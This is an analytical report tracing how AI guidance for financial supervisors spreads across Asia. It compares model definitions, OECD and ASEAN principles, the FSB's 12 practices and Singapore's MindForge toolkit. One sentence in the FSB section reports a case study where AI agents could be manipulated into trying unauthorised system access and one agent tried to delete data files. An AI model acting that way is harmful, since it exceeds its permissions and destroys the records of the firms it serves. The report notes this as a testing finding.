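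### Common words and odd ones

Almost every set of AI principles mentions fairness. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found the theme in all 36 sets it studied, including FEAT, according to IR Global's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*. A supervisor that had never heard of FEAT would very likely use the word too, and much the same is true of "transparency".

The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears in texts that borrowed than in texts that did not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that one text borrowed from another. If "fairness" appears in 99% of texts that borrowed and 97% of those that did not, finding the word raises that chance to only 20.3%. An odd definition that appears in 50% of borrowers and 0.1% of other texts would raise it to more than 99%. (The percentages are invented.)

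Shared errors can be good evidence of borrowing because nobody has a reason to repeat them. If another supervisor's guidelines repeated OJK's wrong date for the FEAT principles, its drafters very probably used OJK's list of references or the source of OJK's error.

The order of a list can also be evidence of borrowing, but the match between Singapore's and Thailand's four headings is only a modest clue. Computer scientists had been holding workshops on "fairness, accountability, and transparency" in machine learning since 2014, and those three words already had a customary order. Only the position of ethics was free, which leaves four possible orders instead of 24 and makes the chance of an accidental match about one in four. The Philippine central bank's AI principles of June 2026 don't follow FEAT's order, since they begin with sustainability and transparency, according to SunStar's *BSP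 issues AI guidelines for financial firms*.

### An American ancestor

Two documents can share unusual wording because both writers copied the same source, even if neither read the other's work. In an article for LSE (2015), Garrett and Jansa report that on two issues US state legislators tended to base their bills on model legislation from interest groups rather than on what other states had tried, so their laws resembled one another.

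Financial supervisors share a source in SR 11-7, the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* that the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued jointly in 2011. It defined a model in words that few people would come up with independently, as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that used "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into "quantitative estimates".

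In 2025 the Philippine central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, proposed rules on model risk for the firms it supervises. Its draft definition of a model, quoted in BusinessWorld's *BSP plans guidelines to manage risks from firms’ use of models*, begins with the same 16 words as the definition in the American guidance, SR 11-7. It then adds "including artificial intelligence and machine learning" and ends with "output" instead of "quantitative estimates". The central bank wrote that it wanted to align with international standards. On this evidence, it almost certainly took the wording from SR 11-7 or from a text based on it.

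One such text comes from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which adopted the American definition in 2023 but also ended it with "output" (Better Regulation, *Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023). The Reserve Bank of India used a shorter version in its 2024 draft on lending models, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*. Japan's Financial Services Agency had published its own definition in *Principles for Model Risk Management* (2021).

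The table gives each definition's Jaccard similarity to the American and British definitions, based on three-word sequences. The calculation ignores punctuation and an opening "a" or "any".

| Definition of a model | Sequences shared with SR 11-7 | Similarity to SR 11-7 | Similarity to the PRA's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, Britain, 2023 | 19 of 22 | 0.86 | (same text) |
| Philippine draft, 2025 | 17 of 30 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
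| Revised US guidance, 2026 | 12 of 27 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Indian draft, 2024 | 7 of 36 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Japan, 2021, in English translation | 2 of 43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Philippine draft is slightly closer to the British text, which may have been its direct source. But the difference is only in the definition's ending, and a drafter who had just added AI to it had good reason to replace "quantitative estimates", because AI can also produce text.

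The Indian and Philippine drafts share five sequences, all from the run "that applies statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical". All five are also in SR 11-7, so the match gives no reason to think that either central bank read the other's draft. A researcher who compared only the two drafts, without knowing about SR 11-7, might mistake the match for evidence that the Philippines had borrowed from India.

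Removing the ancestor's words in this way can also reveal new leads. India's draft and the English version of Japan's principles both contain the phrase "and assumptions to process data into an output". Four of the six sequences in that phrase are in neither the American nor the British definition. India may have consulted the Japanese text, which had been public for almost three years. But the lead is weak because many people would shorten the American wording the same way.

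A drafter can also copy a document's wording without opening the original. PwC's *Model risk management (MRM) in banks* repeats the American definition for Indian banks, and anyone could have copied it from there.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so a supervisor that copies SR 11-7 today is copying wording they have abandoned. *Revised Guidance* covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes generative and agentic AI. As the table shows, the Philippine draft is closer to the 2011 definition than the US replacement is.

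India is moving away from wording that once resembled the American text. On 24 June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published a draft that covers models in general, not just those for lending (*RBI invites public comments on the draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles*, 2026). Its definition of a model is much longer than the earlier one, and most of the wording is new. The draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), counts a loan-pricing spreadsheet as a model if a bank uses it to set rates, whereas the American text excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. The two authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same spreadsheet is a model.

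AI guidance on topics other than model risk probably also has a common source, since researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) have found that the themes of AI guidance largely repeat existing financial rules.

### How translation hides reuse

Japan's definition scores only 0.05 against SR 11-7, but the two documents are very probably related. A month after the Japanese principles came out, an article in the finance magazine 金融財政事情 (2021) noted that early American guidance had helped prompt large institutions to build systems for managing model risk. The Financial Services Agency (2024) put SR 11-7 first in a chronological list of guidance from different countries.

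The rest of the Japanese text gives better evidence than the definition. Like SR 11-7, it lists two numbered causes of model risk, fundamental errors in a model followed by inappropriate use. Both documents also use the phrase "when viewed against" to describe such errors in relation to the model's purpose. This combination is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The English version of Japan's principles is a translation, as *FSA publishes an English translation of Principles for Model Risk Management* shows. If the drafters took an idea from the American text, SR 11-7, they had to put it into Japanese, and a translator then had to put it back into English. The translator also had to rebuild the word order, because Japanese puts the verb at the end of a sentence. SR 11-7's "effective challenge" has a counterpart in Japan's "effective review and challenge".

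If each word has a 60% chance of coming back unchanged, independently of the others, a three-word sequence survives with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If a supervisor copied an entire text of 100 sequences, only about 22 would survive. The two texts would then share 22 of their 178 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.12, which is low enough that a researcher could easily dismiss a complete copy as a coincidence.

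Principles with one-word names are especially hard to compare in translation. The Korean word 신뢰성 can be translated as "credibility", "reliability" or "trustworthiness", so South Korea's credibility principle may be closer to another country's reliability principle than it looks. Translation can also create false matches when a translator chooses a standard phrase that other supervisors already use.

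Comparing the original Japanese or Korean texts with each other avoids some of these problems, but Japanese, Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so software must first decide where each word begins. The order of a list, unusual examples and mistakes are more useful for comparisons across languages because translation usually preserves them.

### India's risk ratings and Singapore's

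India and Singapore both publish in English, and their recent drafts share rating factors, which are more specific than general principles. The three factors in MAS's November 2025 draft are impact, complexity and reliance, which includes autonomy. In its June 2026 draft, the Reserve Bank of India asks firms to rate all models by complexity and materiality, which includes a model's impact on the firm and possible effects on consumers. For AI models, firms should also consider "the extent of reliance and the level of autonomy".

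Indian officials had seven months to read the Singapore draft, but older guidance explains much of the similarity in wording. SR 11-7 said that model risk grew with complexity, extent of use and potential impact, and Japan's principles suggest rating models by materiality, complexity and usage. Neither list pairs reliance with autonomy, so this pairing is the best sign that Singapore's draft directly influenced India's wording.

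The shared wording is still only a few words long, and people who worry about AI agents often mention both reliance and autonomy. The Reserve Bank had also received its own committee's report on AI in August 2025. If that report or an early draft already paired reliance with autonomy, India cannot have taken the pairing from Singapore's November text. If the pairing first appeared in a version from early 2026, and the working papers included MAS's draft, the case for borrowing would be strong.

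### The OECD's definition of AI

The definitions of AI in the OECD's 2025 review are a natural test of what happens when governments do and do not use a common text. Under the OECD's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. Under the same definition, systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. This wording is unusual enough that someone writing a definition from scratch would be unlikely to arrive at it.

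The OECD names six jurisdictions whose definitions align with its own: Indonesia, Korea, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and Viet Nam. It lists seven whose definitions do not fully align: Cambodia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Chinese Taipei and Thailand. The other six in the review appear in neither group.

The seven definitions that don't follow the OECD's give a rough idea of what officials write on their own. Five compare machines with people. Cambodia's, for example, refers to emulating the human brain, and Sri Lanka's to tasks that would normally require human intelligence. Malaysia's is similar but puts more weight on amplifying human ingenuity. India's securities regulator defines AI tools largely by how the firms it regulates use them. Since officials so readily compare machines with people, the six definitions that are instead close to the OECD's are good evidence of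 a common source.

That source need not be the OECD. The European Union based the definition in its AI Act on the OECD's, so a supervisor could have found similar words there. One of the six could also have copied from another. The OECD does not explain how close a definition must be to count as aligned, and it does not print the six texts side by side. Testing the claim would require collecting them and measuring the overlap.

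Pressure from the OECD does not explain the pattern well. Korea and Japan are both members, but only Korea's definition aligns with the OECD's. Indonesia and Thailand both hope to join, but only Indonesia's definition aligns. Dates may explain some of the differences, since Malaysia's definition comes from a plan that began in 2021, before the OECD updated its definition.

Many of these definitions do not come from financial supervisors. Thailand's is from an agency for electronic transactions, Malaysia's from a national technology plan and Japan's from its AI Act. The OECD warns that they may not be official national definitions. A central bank may use a different definition in its own guidance, and comparing that one instead could move its country from one group to the other, even though neither text had changed.

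## Standard setters and networks of supervisors

The OECD counts six Asian jurisdictions whose definitions of AI are close to its own. They could have taken the wording directly from the OECD, from another international body, or from a neighbour that had already used it. Guidance for banks can spread in the same ways. International bodies publish texts that national officials adapt, and supervisors share ideas through regional networks, bilateral agreements and conferences. National supervisors can also influence the international texts, because they supply many of the people who write them.

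### What the international bodies have issued

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They apply to the whole economy and cover five areas. AI should contribute to inclusive growth and sustainable development, and it should respect human rights and democratic values, a heading that also takes in fairness and privacy. Systems should be transparent and explainable, as well as robust, secure and safe, and the people who build or use them should be accountable for how they work. Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment that is not legally binding. In June 2019 G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text, so these also have the backing of China, India and Indonesia, which are not OECD members.

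The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, published a short newsletter on AI and machine learning in March 2022. The Committee reported its members' discussions of explainability, governance and financial stability, and said it was not issuing new guidance. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) went further in 2025 with a paper on how its existing principles apply to AI. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier IAIS text called the OECD's definition of AI a useful reference. An insurance supervisor could therefore adopt the OECD's definition from the IAIS without consulting the OECD.

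IOSCO, the body of securities regulators, published an AI toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026, following its 2021 report on AI. The toolkit is non-binding and non-prescriptive, and covers the whole life of an AI system and every type of AI, from older machine learning to agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes it as part of a phased approach. IOSCO is now reviewing how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

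A securities regulator could use IOSCO's toolkit in its inspections without changing its published guidance. Tracing IOSCO's influence would then require comparing examiners' checklists, which supervisors rarely publish.

| Body | Main texts on AI | Written for | Members in East, South and Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI Principles, 2019, updated 2024 | Governments, and those who build or use AI | Japan, Korea |
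| FSB | Sound practices, October 2026 | Boards and senior managers of financial firms | China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Singapore |
| Basel Committee | Newsletter, 2022 | Banks and their supervisors | China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Singapore; Malaysia observes |
| IOSCO | Report, 2021; toolkit, May 2026 | Securities regulators and firms | Securities regulators of most jurisdictions |
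| IAIS | Paper on supervising AI, 2025 | Insurance supervisors | Insurance supervisors of most jurisdictions |
| Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS | *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, December 2024 | Supervisors | None of its own; central banks own the BIS |

No text in the table obliges a member to issue guidance on AI. The consultation version of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) opens with a notice that the board's activities and decisions "shall not be binding". Members of the Basel Committee have promised to adopt its capital standards, but that promise does not cover its newsletters. Coercion by these bodies is therefore unlikely to explain Asia's AI guidance, except perhaps where a government hopes to join the OECD.

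FSB membership is also a poor guide to what an authority has done. Of the eight jurisdictions compared earlier, only Malaysia and Thailand are not members. Thailand has nevertheless issued guidelines very similar to Singapore's, while Japan, a member, has published a discussion paper that sets no expectations for firms. Non-members still have some access to the FSB, which runs a consultative group for Asia that includes Malaysia and Thailand. The FSB's (2026) list of responses also includes one from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from developing countries.

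Nearly every major supervisor in the region had already issued guidance on AI by the time the FSB published its practices, so those practices could not have influenced that earlier guidance. The older international texts could have, except in the case of the FEAT principles, which are older than every text in the table.

### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB consulted on its practices in June 2026 and published the final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12 practices. Four concern the whole organisation: strategic direction, accountability, AI risk management, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight cover the life of an AI system: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. After the consultation, the FSB added material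 on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Fairness has no heading of its own among the 12 practices, although it is prominent in the guidance of Singapore, Hong Kong and Thailand. The FSB's job is to protect the financial system as a whole, and a lender that unfairly denies loans to women does not usually endanger it. This difference could help to trace influence, because if a supervisor's next guideline used the FSB's headings and left out fairness, it would probably be based more on the FSB's work than on FEAT.

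The FSB describes the practices as voluntary, and on its consultation page called them a "menu" from which firms could choose (FSB, 2026). But in its press release, it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them (FSB, 2026). Some firms evidently worry that supervisors will treat the menu as a list of requirements. In a letter of 21 July, GFMA (2026), a global association of financial trade bodies, asked the FSB to prevent this. For example, it wanted the FSB to present AI inventories kept with dedicated tools as one option among several.

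#### Asian influence on the FSB

GFMA addressed its letter to Ho Hern Shin, who leads the FSB's work on AI. Ho is also a deputy managing director of MAS, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. An official from the Asian authority with the longest record on AI in finance therefore led the writing of the main international text on the subject.

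MAS published its draft guidelines seven months before the FSB's consultation report. Both texts start with oversight by senior leaders, then cover risk management, and treat data, testing and explainability as part of a system's life cycle. DIGIT reports that the FSB wants human oversight to match the "risks, complexity and autonomy" of each application, which is close to the three rating factors in MAS's draft. Ho's team very probably used the MAS draft. However, the FSB writes that it built on the work of many national and regional authorities, and almost any group of bank supervisors would start with oversight by the board.

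The FSB's work makes it harder to show that Singapore influenced India. The Reserve Bank of India's draft of 24 June 2026 pairs reliance with autonomy, much as MAS's draft had done. But India is a member of the FSB, which had published its consultation report two weeks earlier, and members normally see such reports well before the public does. Indian officials may therefore have found these ideas in the FSB's papers without reading MAS's draft. Even then, the ideas might have come from Singapore, because a MAS official led the FSB's work. Comparing only the Indian and Singaporean texts could not reveal this route through the FSB.

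Japan may have influenced the FSB as well. In March 2025 its Financial Services Agency warned firms about the risk of not trying AI. The FSB made a similar point 15 months later, and GFMA welcomed its recognition that "not adopting AI itself may create risks". The Japanese agency sits on the FSB and could have argued for this. The financial firms and technology vendors that the FSB consulted could also have done so, and they had a commercial interest in making the point.

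Hong Kong's link with the FSB is harder to interpret. The HKMA published its framework on accountability, resilience and trust on 15 October, the same day the FSB published its final report. As an FSB member, the HKMA would have known the report's contents and probably its release date, so it may have chosen the day deliberately. But the framework's three headings do not follow the FSB's list, and the HKMA must have started writing it long before October.

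### Old themes in new guidance

The Financial Stability Institute, which trains supervisors and publishes papers on regulation, is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In the institute's December 2024 paper on AI (*FSI Insights* No. 63), Crisanto and colleagues reviewed AI guidance that applies across the economy, along with texts for finance, and found five common themes: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Newer guidance put more weight on privacy, safety and security, and some of the latest also covered sustainability and intellectual property.

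Their main finding is that existing financial rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already contain the common themes. They suggest this may be why most financial authorities had not written separate rules on AI. Some had issued only broad principles that repeated the themes, and only a few had issued regulations specifically on firms' use of AI.

This finding supports common cause as an explanation, because supervisors could have written AI principles by extending rules they already had. But many supervisors took their older rules on governance and risk from international standards, so two AI guidelines may be similar because of diffusion that happened decades ago, even if the AI guidance itself did not diffuse.

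The paper is better evidence about themes than about wording or controls, because "accountability" can cover both a rule that a director must sign off each model and a rule that customers can appeal. Its newer material came particularly from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, Britain and the United States, so it provides little evidence of whether Indonesia or Thailand, for example, extended their own older rules or borrowed from elsewhere.

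Crisanto and colleagues also identified areas where the older rules may not be enough: governance, staff expertise, model risk, data, new types of financial company, and oversight of outside technology suppliers. On governance, they thought supervisors might need to specify the role of human intervention. On model risk, they suggested telling banks what kind of explanation an AI model should allow. A supervisor could use these suggestions as an outline for its own guidance.

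One of the paper's four authors, Cris Benson Leuterio, worked at the Philippine central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas. In 2025 the bank proposed rules on model risk that explicitly covered AI, and in June 2026 it issued AI principles that begin with sustainability. The paper had discussed both subjects. Leuterio may have taken the paper's lessons back to Manila, or drawn on the bank's existing plans when working on the paper. The bank could also have taken its opening on sustainability from the OECD, whose first principle includes sustainable development. Drafts from before and after December 2024 would help to distinguish these possibilities.

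International work has not yet produced a common definition of AI. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues saw definitions moving towards the OECD's but called for international work on a shared vocabulary. About 19 months later, GFMA wrote that its members still faced significant fragmentation, even in basic definitions, within certain regions that it did not name. GFMA has reason to stress the problem, because common rules would save its members money.

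### The ASEAN guides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024 and an expanded guide for generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary and apply to AI in general, not just in finance. The 2024 guide is for companies and governments that use AI commercially, and excludes military uses.

Chadwick, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in ASEAN*, list the seven principles of the 2024 guide. Each has a counterpart in the OECD's text:

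| ASEAN guide, 2024 | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Fairness and equity | Fairness, under human rights and democratic values |
| Security and safety | Robustness, security and safety |
| Robustness and reliability | Robustness, security and safety |
| Human-centricity | Well-being and human rights |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, under human rights and democratic values |
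| Accountability and integrity | Accountability |

The most visible difference from the OECD's principles is that ASEAN's have no heading for human rights or democratic values. ASEAN's members include one-party states and a military-dominated government as well as democracies, and they decide by consensus, so such a heading would have been hard to agree on. If the drafters started from the OECD's text, they adapted it to their region. Chadwick and colleagues find broad agreement between ASEAN's principles and those of the OECD, the United Nations, its cultural agency UNESCO and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Because so many similar texts were available, the resemblance to the OECD's principles does not prove that the OECD was the source.

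The 2025 guide has a much clearer source. Chadwick and colleagues list the nine areas in which it makes recommendations: accountability, data, system development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024, covers the same nine areas in the same order. Nine headings can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and some of these headings are unusual, so ASEAN almost certainly took the list from Singapore.

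This is much stronger evidence of borrowing than the match between FEAT's four headings and Thailand's. However, the framework came from Singapore's digital agencies, not from MAS, and the borrower was a regional bloc, not a bank supervisor. To connect the guide with financial guidance, a researcher would have to find its more unusual headings in a supervisor's text. A central bank that wrote about "content provenance", meaning records of where a text or image came from, might have taken the idea from the ASEAN guide and so indirectly from Singapore.

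Not every country has the means to use a common text. Chadwick and colleagues describe Singapore's framework as mature and Vietnam as an emerging leader. They say Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines are catching up, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are at an early stage. Laos is working with UNESCO to assess its readiness for AI, and Cambodia is preparing its national strategy with a United Nations commission. In such countries an international adviser could have more influence than any neighbouring supervisor. ASEAN's flexible approach lets these governments introduce reforms in stages, but Chadwick and colleagues warn that without practical support the principles may remain "only aspirational".

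### Networks of central banks

Supervisors also deal with one another directly. The South East Asian Central Banks (SEACEN) Research and Training Centre, based in Kuala Lumpur, runs courses and does research for central banks across the Asia-Pacific. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) reports on a survey of 33 central banks and monetary authorities, of which 19 replied. MAS, the HKMA, Bank Negara Malaysia, the Bank of Thailand and the Reserve Bank of India were among them.

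The survey covered central banks' own use of AI, not their supervision of commercial banks that use it. Of the 19 that replied, 17 used AI tools, most often for economic analysis. The part of the report on collaboration mostly describes cooperation between departments within each central bank. Respondents wrote about steering committees, staff who lacked AI skills, and departments that worked in isolation. These answers cannot show that one central bank changed another's guidance.

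The responses do suggest another way guidance could become similar without borrowing. Of the respondents, 18 named information security as a risk of using AI, 16 named dependence on outside suppliers, and 15 named problems with interpreting models or holding someone accountable for them. Central banks described controls for reducing these risks in their own offices, such as human review, audits, checks on suppliers and tests for bias. A supervisor that has just written such rules for its own staff could easily ask banks to follow similar ones. If several did so, their guidance would look alike because their offices had faced the same problems.

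The agreement among central banks may partly reflect how SEACEN asked the questions, because people who choose from similar lists of risks tend to report similar risks. SEACEN staff drew on the design of a similar BIS survey of seven central banks in the Americas, which is the clearest borrowing in the report. They then compared the two sets of results and found strong agreement about where AI is useful and which risks it brings.

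SEACEN does not always reach the officials who write AI guidance for banks. Bank Indonesia and the Bank of Korea answered the survey, but OJK wrote Indonesia's guidance and the Financial Services Commission wrote Korea's. Japan had no respondent. Ideas could therefore pass directly through the network between MAS and the Bank of Thailand, for example, but would need a further step within Indonesia to reach OJK.

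One respondent to SEACEN's survey wrote that it had set up a committee to develop a "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement" of AI. SEACEN did not identify the institution, but the Reserve Bank of India's framework has this name. Any central bank that read the survey report could learn about the Indian committee, but showing that this exposure had an effect would require finding a reader that acted on it.

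SEACEN's own advice could have more influence. In their June 2026 policy brief, Chadwick and colleagues recommended that supervisors set expectations on board accountability, model validation, explainability, outside suppliers, consumer protection and incident reporting. They suggested starting with guidance and moving to formal requirements if needed. They also proposed joint workshops, shared classifications of AI and common templates for supervisors. The templates would quickly make supervisors' documents more alike, because officials with little time could fill them in instead of drafting their own. The brief came out too late to have influenced the 2025 guidelines, but it could affect central banks that have not yet written any.

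The Executives' Meeting of East Asia-Pacific Central Banks (EMEAP) is a smaller group, made up of the central banks of Australia, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Its working group on banking supervision lets officials compare plans in private before they publish them. That privacy could make it an important channel, though one that leaves few public traces. The working group's agendas and papers would show whether members discussed AI guidance before the burst of publications in 2025.

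### Agreements, training and conferences

Singapore reached cooperation agreements with Indonesia and Britain in November 2025. OJK had published its guidelines for banks seven months earlier, so the Indonesian agreement cannot explain them. OJK had already listed eight Singaporean texts among its references, so its officials did not need an agreement to find them. An agreement might give them unpublished information, such as MAS examiners' experience of which banks had trouble with an inventory.

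Shared training could make guidance similar even if the teachers never recommend a particular country's text. If officials from ten central banks take the same course and learn to divide AI risks into data, models and suppliers, their later guidelines may use that division without citing the course or one another. The Financial Stability Institute and SEACEN both train supervisors, and IOSCO plans to help its members in emerging markets build capacity, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO publishes 2026 workplan* (2026). A researcher could compare the course materials with guidance written by people who attended and people who did not.

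An official on secondment works temporarily at another authority, often for months, and can bring home unpublished drafts, working habits and contacts. A list of secondments would be a good start for research, but it would have to show what each official worked on, because someone who spent a year on payment systems in Singapore may never have discussed AI guidance there.

Conferences bring many people into brief contact. On 19 November 2026, the head of MAS spoke about safe AI agents at the Singapore FinTech Festival (Chia, 2026, *Advancing the Future of Finance*). By 25 November the HKMA had published a paper on agentic AI. It could hardly have written the paper in response to the speech in six days, so the two authorities were probably working on the same new technology at the same time. If the speech influenced Hong Kong, the effect will appear in a later text.

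### Do such networks change policy?

The best evidence that networks of supervisors spread rules between countries comes from rules against insider trading, in which people buy or sell securities using confidential information. In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) collected data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. They examined how a country's links with foreign regulators related to whether it adopted such rules and, separately, whether it later enforced them.

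Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt rules against insider trading, and members of IOSCO were more likely to enforce rules they had recently adopted. Counting adoption alone would overstate the rules' success, because many countries did little to enforce them. By 2000, 87 countries had insider trading laws but only 38 had ever prosecuted a case, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012).

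The study covers 116 countries over 30 years, which gives up to 3,480 country-year observations, compared with at most 160 for Asian AI guidance up to 2025. The policy it covers also has a visible result, since prosecutions are public. Outsiders usually don't hear about it when an examiner asks a bank harder questions about its loan model.

The main doubt is whether the countries that join a network would have enforced the law anyway. Suppose 100 countries have new insider trading laws, and 50 of them already intend to enforce them. If 40 of those 50 join IOSCO, along with 20 of the other 50, then 40 of the 60 members (67%) will enforce the law, compared with 10 of the 40 non-members (25%). Members enforce the law much more often in this invented example, even though joining changed nobody's behaviour. Bach and Newman later wrote in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*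 (2014) that researchers knew very little about why jurisdictions join such networks.

An agreement among IOSCO's members provides a partial answer. After the attacks of September 2001, heads of state pressed for closer cooperation on terrorist finance and money laundering, and regulators drew up a multilateral memorandum on sharing information. Because the pressure came from above, countries' links under the memorandum probably depended less on how keen their securities regulators already were. A study summarised on the Oxford Law Blogs (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became much more likely to act against US-listed foreign firms once their home countries had joined the memorandum, and that bilateral arrangements made no discernible difference.

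This result is compatible with the 2010 study, in which direct ties to powerful regulators did matter. The 2010 study measured whether countries adopted rules, while the SEC study measured whether an American agency acted against foreign firms. A bilateral tie could persuade a government to pass a law without giving American investigators the bank records they need. The weak result for bilateral arrangements therefore does not show that Singapore's agreements of November 2025 are useless, but it is a good reason not to count a signed agreement as evidence that anything has changed.

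The findings apply only loosely to AI. The SEC could offer foreign regulators help with cases and had power over foreign firms that wanted to raise money in New York. No regulator has comparable power over AI guidance in Asia. MAS has prestige and experience, but it cannot close a large capital market to countries that ignore FEAT. The memorandum also worked by giving investigators evidence they had lacked, while networks that discuss AI mostly exchange ideas.

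IOSCO membership is also of little use for a statistical test, because most securities regulators in the region already belong and there are hardly any non-members to compare them with. A researcher would need a measure that varies more, such as which authorities sent staff to a working group on AI. Even then, authorities already planning guidance would be the most likely to send someone.

### Influence and mere contact in AI guidance

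For AI, researchers have direct evidence from what supervisors cite, who helped write international texts, and the reasons supervisors give. The references in papers by OJK and the Japanese agency show that officials knew the foreign texts, but not that those texts led them to act.

Joint authorship shows that an official had a chance to influence a text. Ho's position at the FSB is stronger evidence of influence than Leuterio's work on the BIS paper, because the leader of a group can decide what its members read first and which disputes go to a vote or a redraft. Still, a chair often has to defend a compromise that their home regulator would not have chosen. The final text, for instance, has no fairness heading, unlike FEAT and MAS's draft. Successive drafts with each member's comments would show how much of the final text came from Singapore.

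The Philippine central bank gave alignment with international standards as a reason for its model risk rules, and the American wording in its definition of a model supports this. But that wording came from national regulators in Washington, not an international standard setter. When a supervisor refers to "international standards", it may mean the practice of a few influential countries.

Most of the other links so far are only contacts. The Bank of Japan announced the FSB's final report on its website a day after publication, which brought it to the attention of Japanese banks but did not commit anyone to using it. Central banks met at SEACEN, officials attended the festival in Singapore, and governments signed agreements. These contacts make it plausible that regulators writing later texts had access to earlier ones. But nearly every authority in the region had such contacts, including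 those that issued no guidance.

The influence of the FSB's report should be easier to measure than that of the older texts, because the report has a known date, 12 distinctive headings and no heading for fairness. Several Asian authorities have yet to issue detailed guidance for banks, and Malaysia's was still at the discussion stage in September 2026. Researchers could collect these authorities' plans now and compare them with the guidance the authorities eventually publish. If a central bank planned to include a fairness principle and then replaced its outline with the FSB's 12 headings, the change would be hard to explain as an independent response to the same problem.

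## Consultants, banks and trade associations

HSBC and Standard Chartered helped MAS develop its AI toolkit, and both do business in many of the countries whose supervisors have written AI guidance. Firms like these can carry ideas between authorities that have no contact with each other. They respond to consultations in several countries, often through a trade association, help officials draft tools, and buy or sell compliance templates that work the same way everywhere.

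Banks prefer rules they can meet with their existing systems, and consultancies want work. Their papers are therefore good evidence of what they wanted supervisors to do, but not of whether supervisors should do it.

### Veritas and MindForge

The FEAT principles did not specify how firms should test their models for fairness, and MAS turned to private firms for the methods. According to Linklaters, MAS worked with a consortium of financial institutions, consultancies and technology companies on the Veritas initiative, which produced a methodology and a toolkit between 2020 and 2023.

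MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023, at first to study generative AI in banking. FF News lists 11 participants in phase one: MAS, the Association of Banks in Singapore, six banks (DBS, OCBC, United Overseas Bank, Standard Chartered, Citi Singapore and HSBC), the consultancy Accenture, and the technology companies Google Cloud and Microsoft. They sorted the risks of generative AI into seven groups, which include all four FEAT headings. They also listed the components a bank needs to run generative AI. The list is designed to work on any supplier's platform, although two large suppliers, Google Cloud and Microsoft, helped to write it.

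Phase two added insurers and asset managers, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge*, and the consortium grew to 24 members. Fintech News Singapore's list of members includes the banks DBS, HSBC and Standard Chartered, the asset manager BlackRock, the insurer MSIG, and the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA.

The March 2026 toolkit consists of a long "operationalisation" handbook and a supplement of case studies from individual firms. The consortium had already published a shorter handbook for executives. The main members supplied examples of good practice for the long handbook, according to Linklaters. An Accenture team "supported the development" of the long handbook, according to *Managing AI Risk* (2026), the Singapore FinTech Association's invitation to hear the team explain it to practitioners. That could mean anything from organising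 meetings to writing most of the text.

The executive handbook has 17 "considerations" that largely overlap with MAS's draft guidelines. One consideration is that a bank should track changes to each AI use after launch, which is hard when the changes come from a supplier. Fintech News Singapore gives the example of a supplier automatically rolling out a patch under a contract that doesn't specifically address such updates.

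In Linklaters' list of the 17 considerations, none has fairness in its name. The bank instead checks that each use is compatible with "ethical, regulatory, and organisational standards". The FSB's 12 practices also have no fairness heading, so a later Asian guideline without one could have followed either text. A researcher would need some other feature to tell which one it followed.

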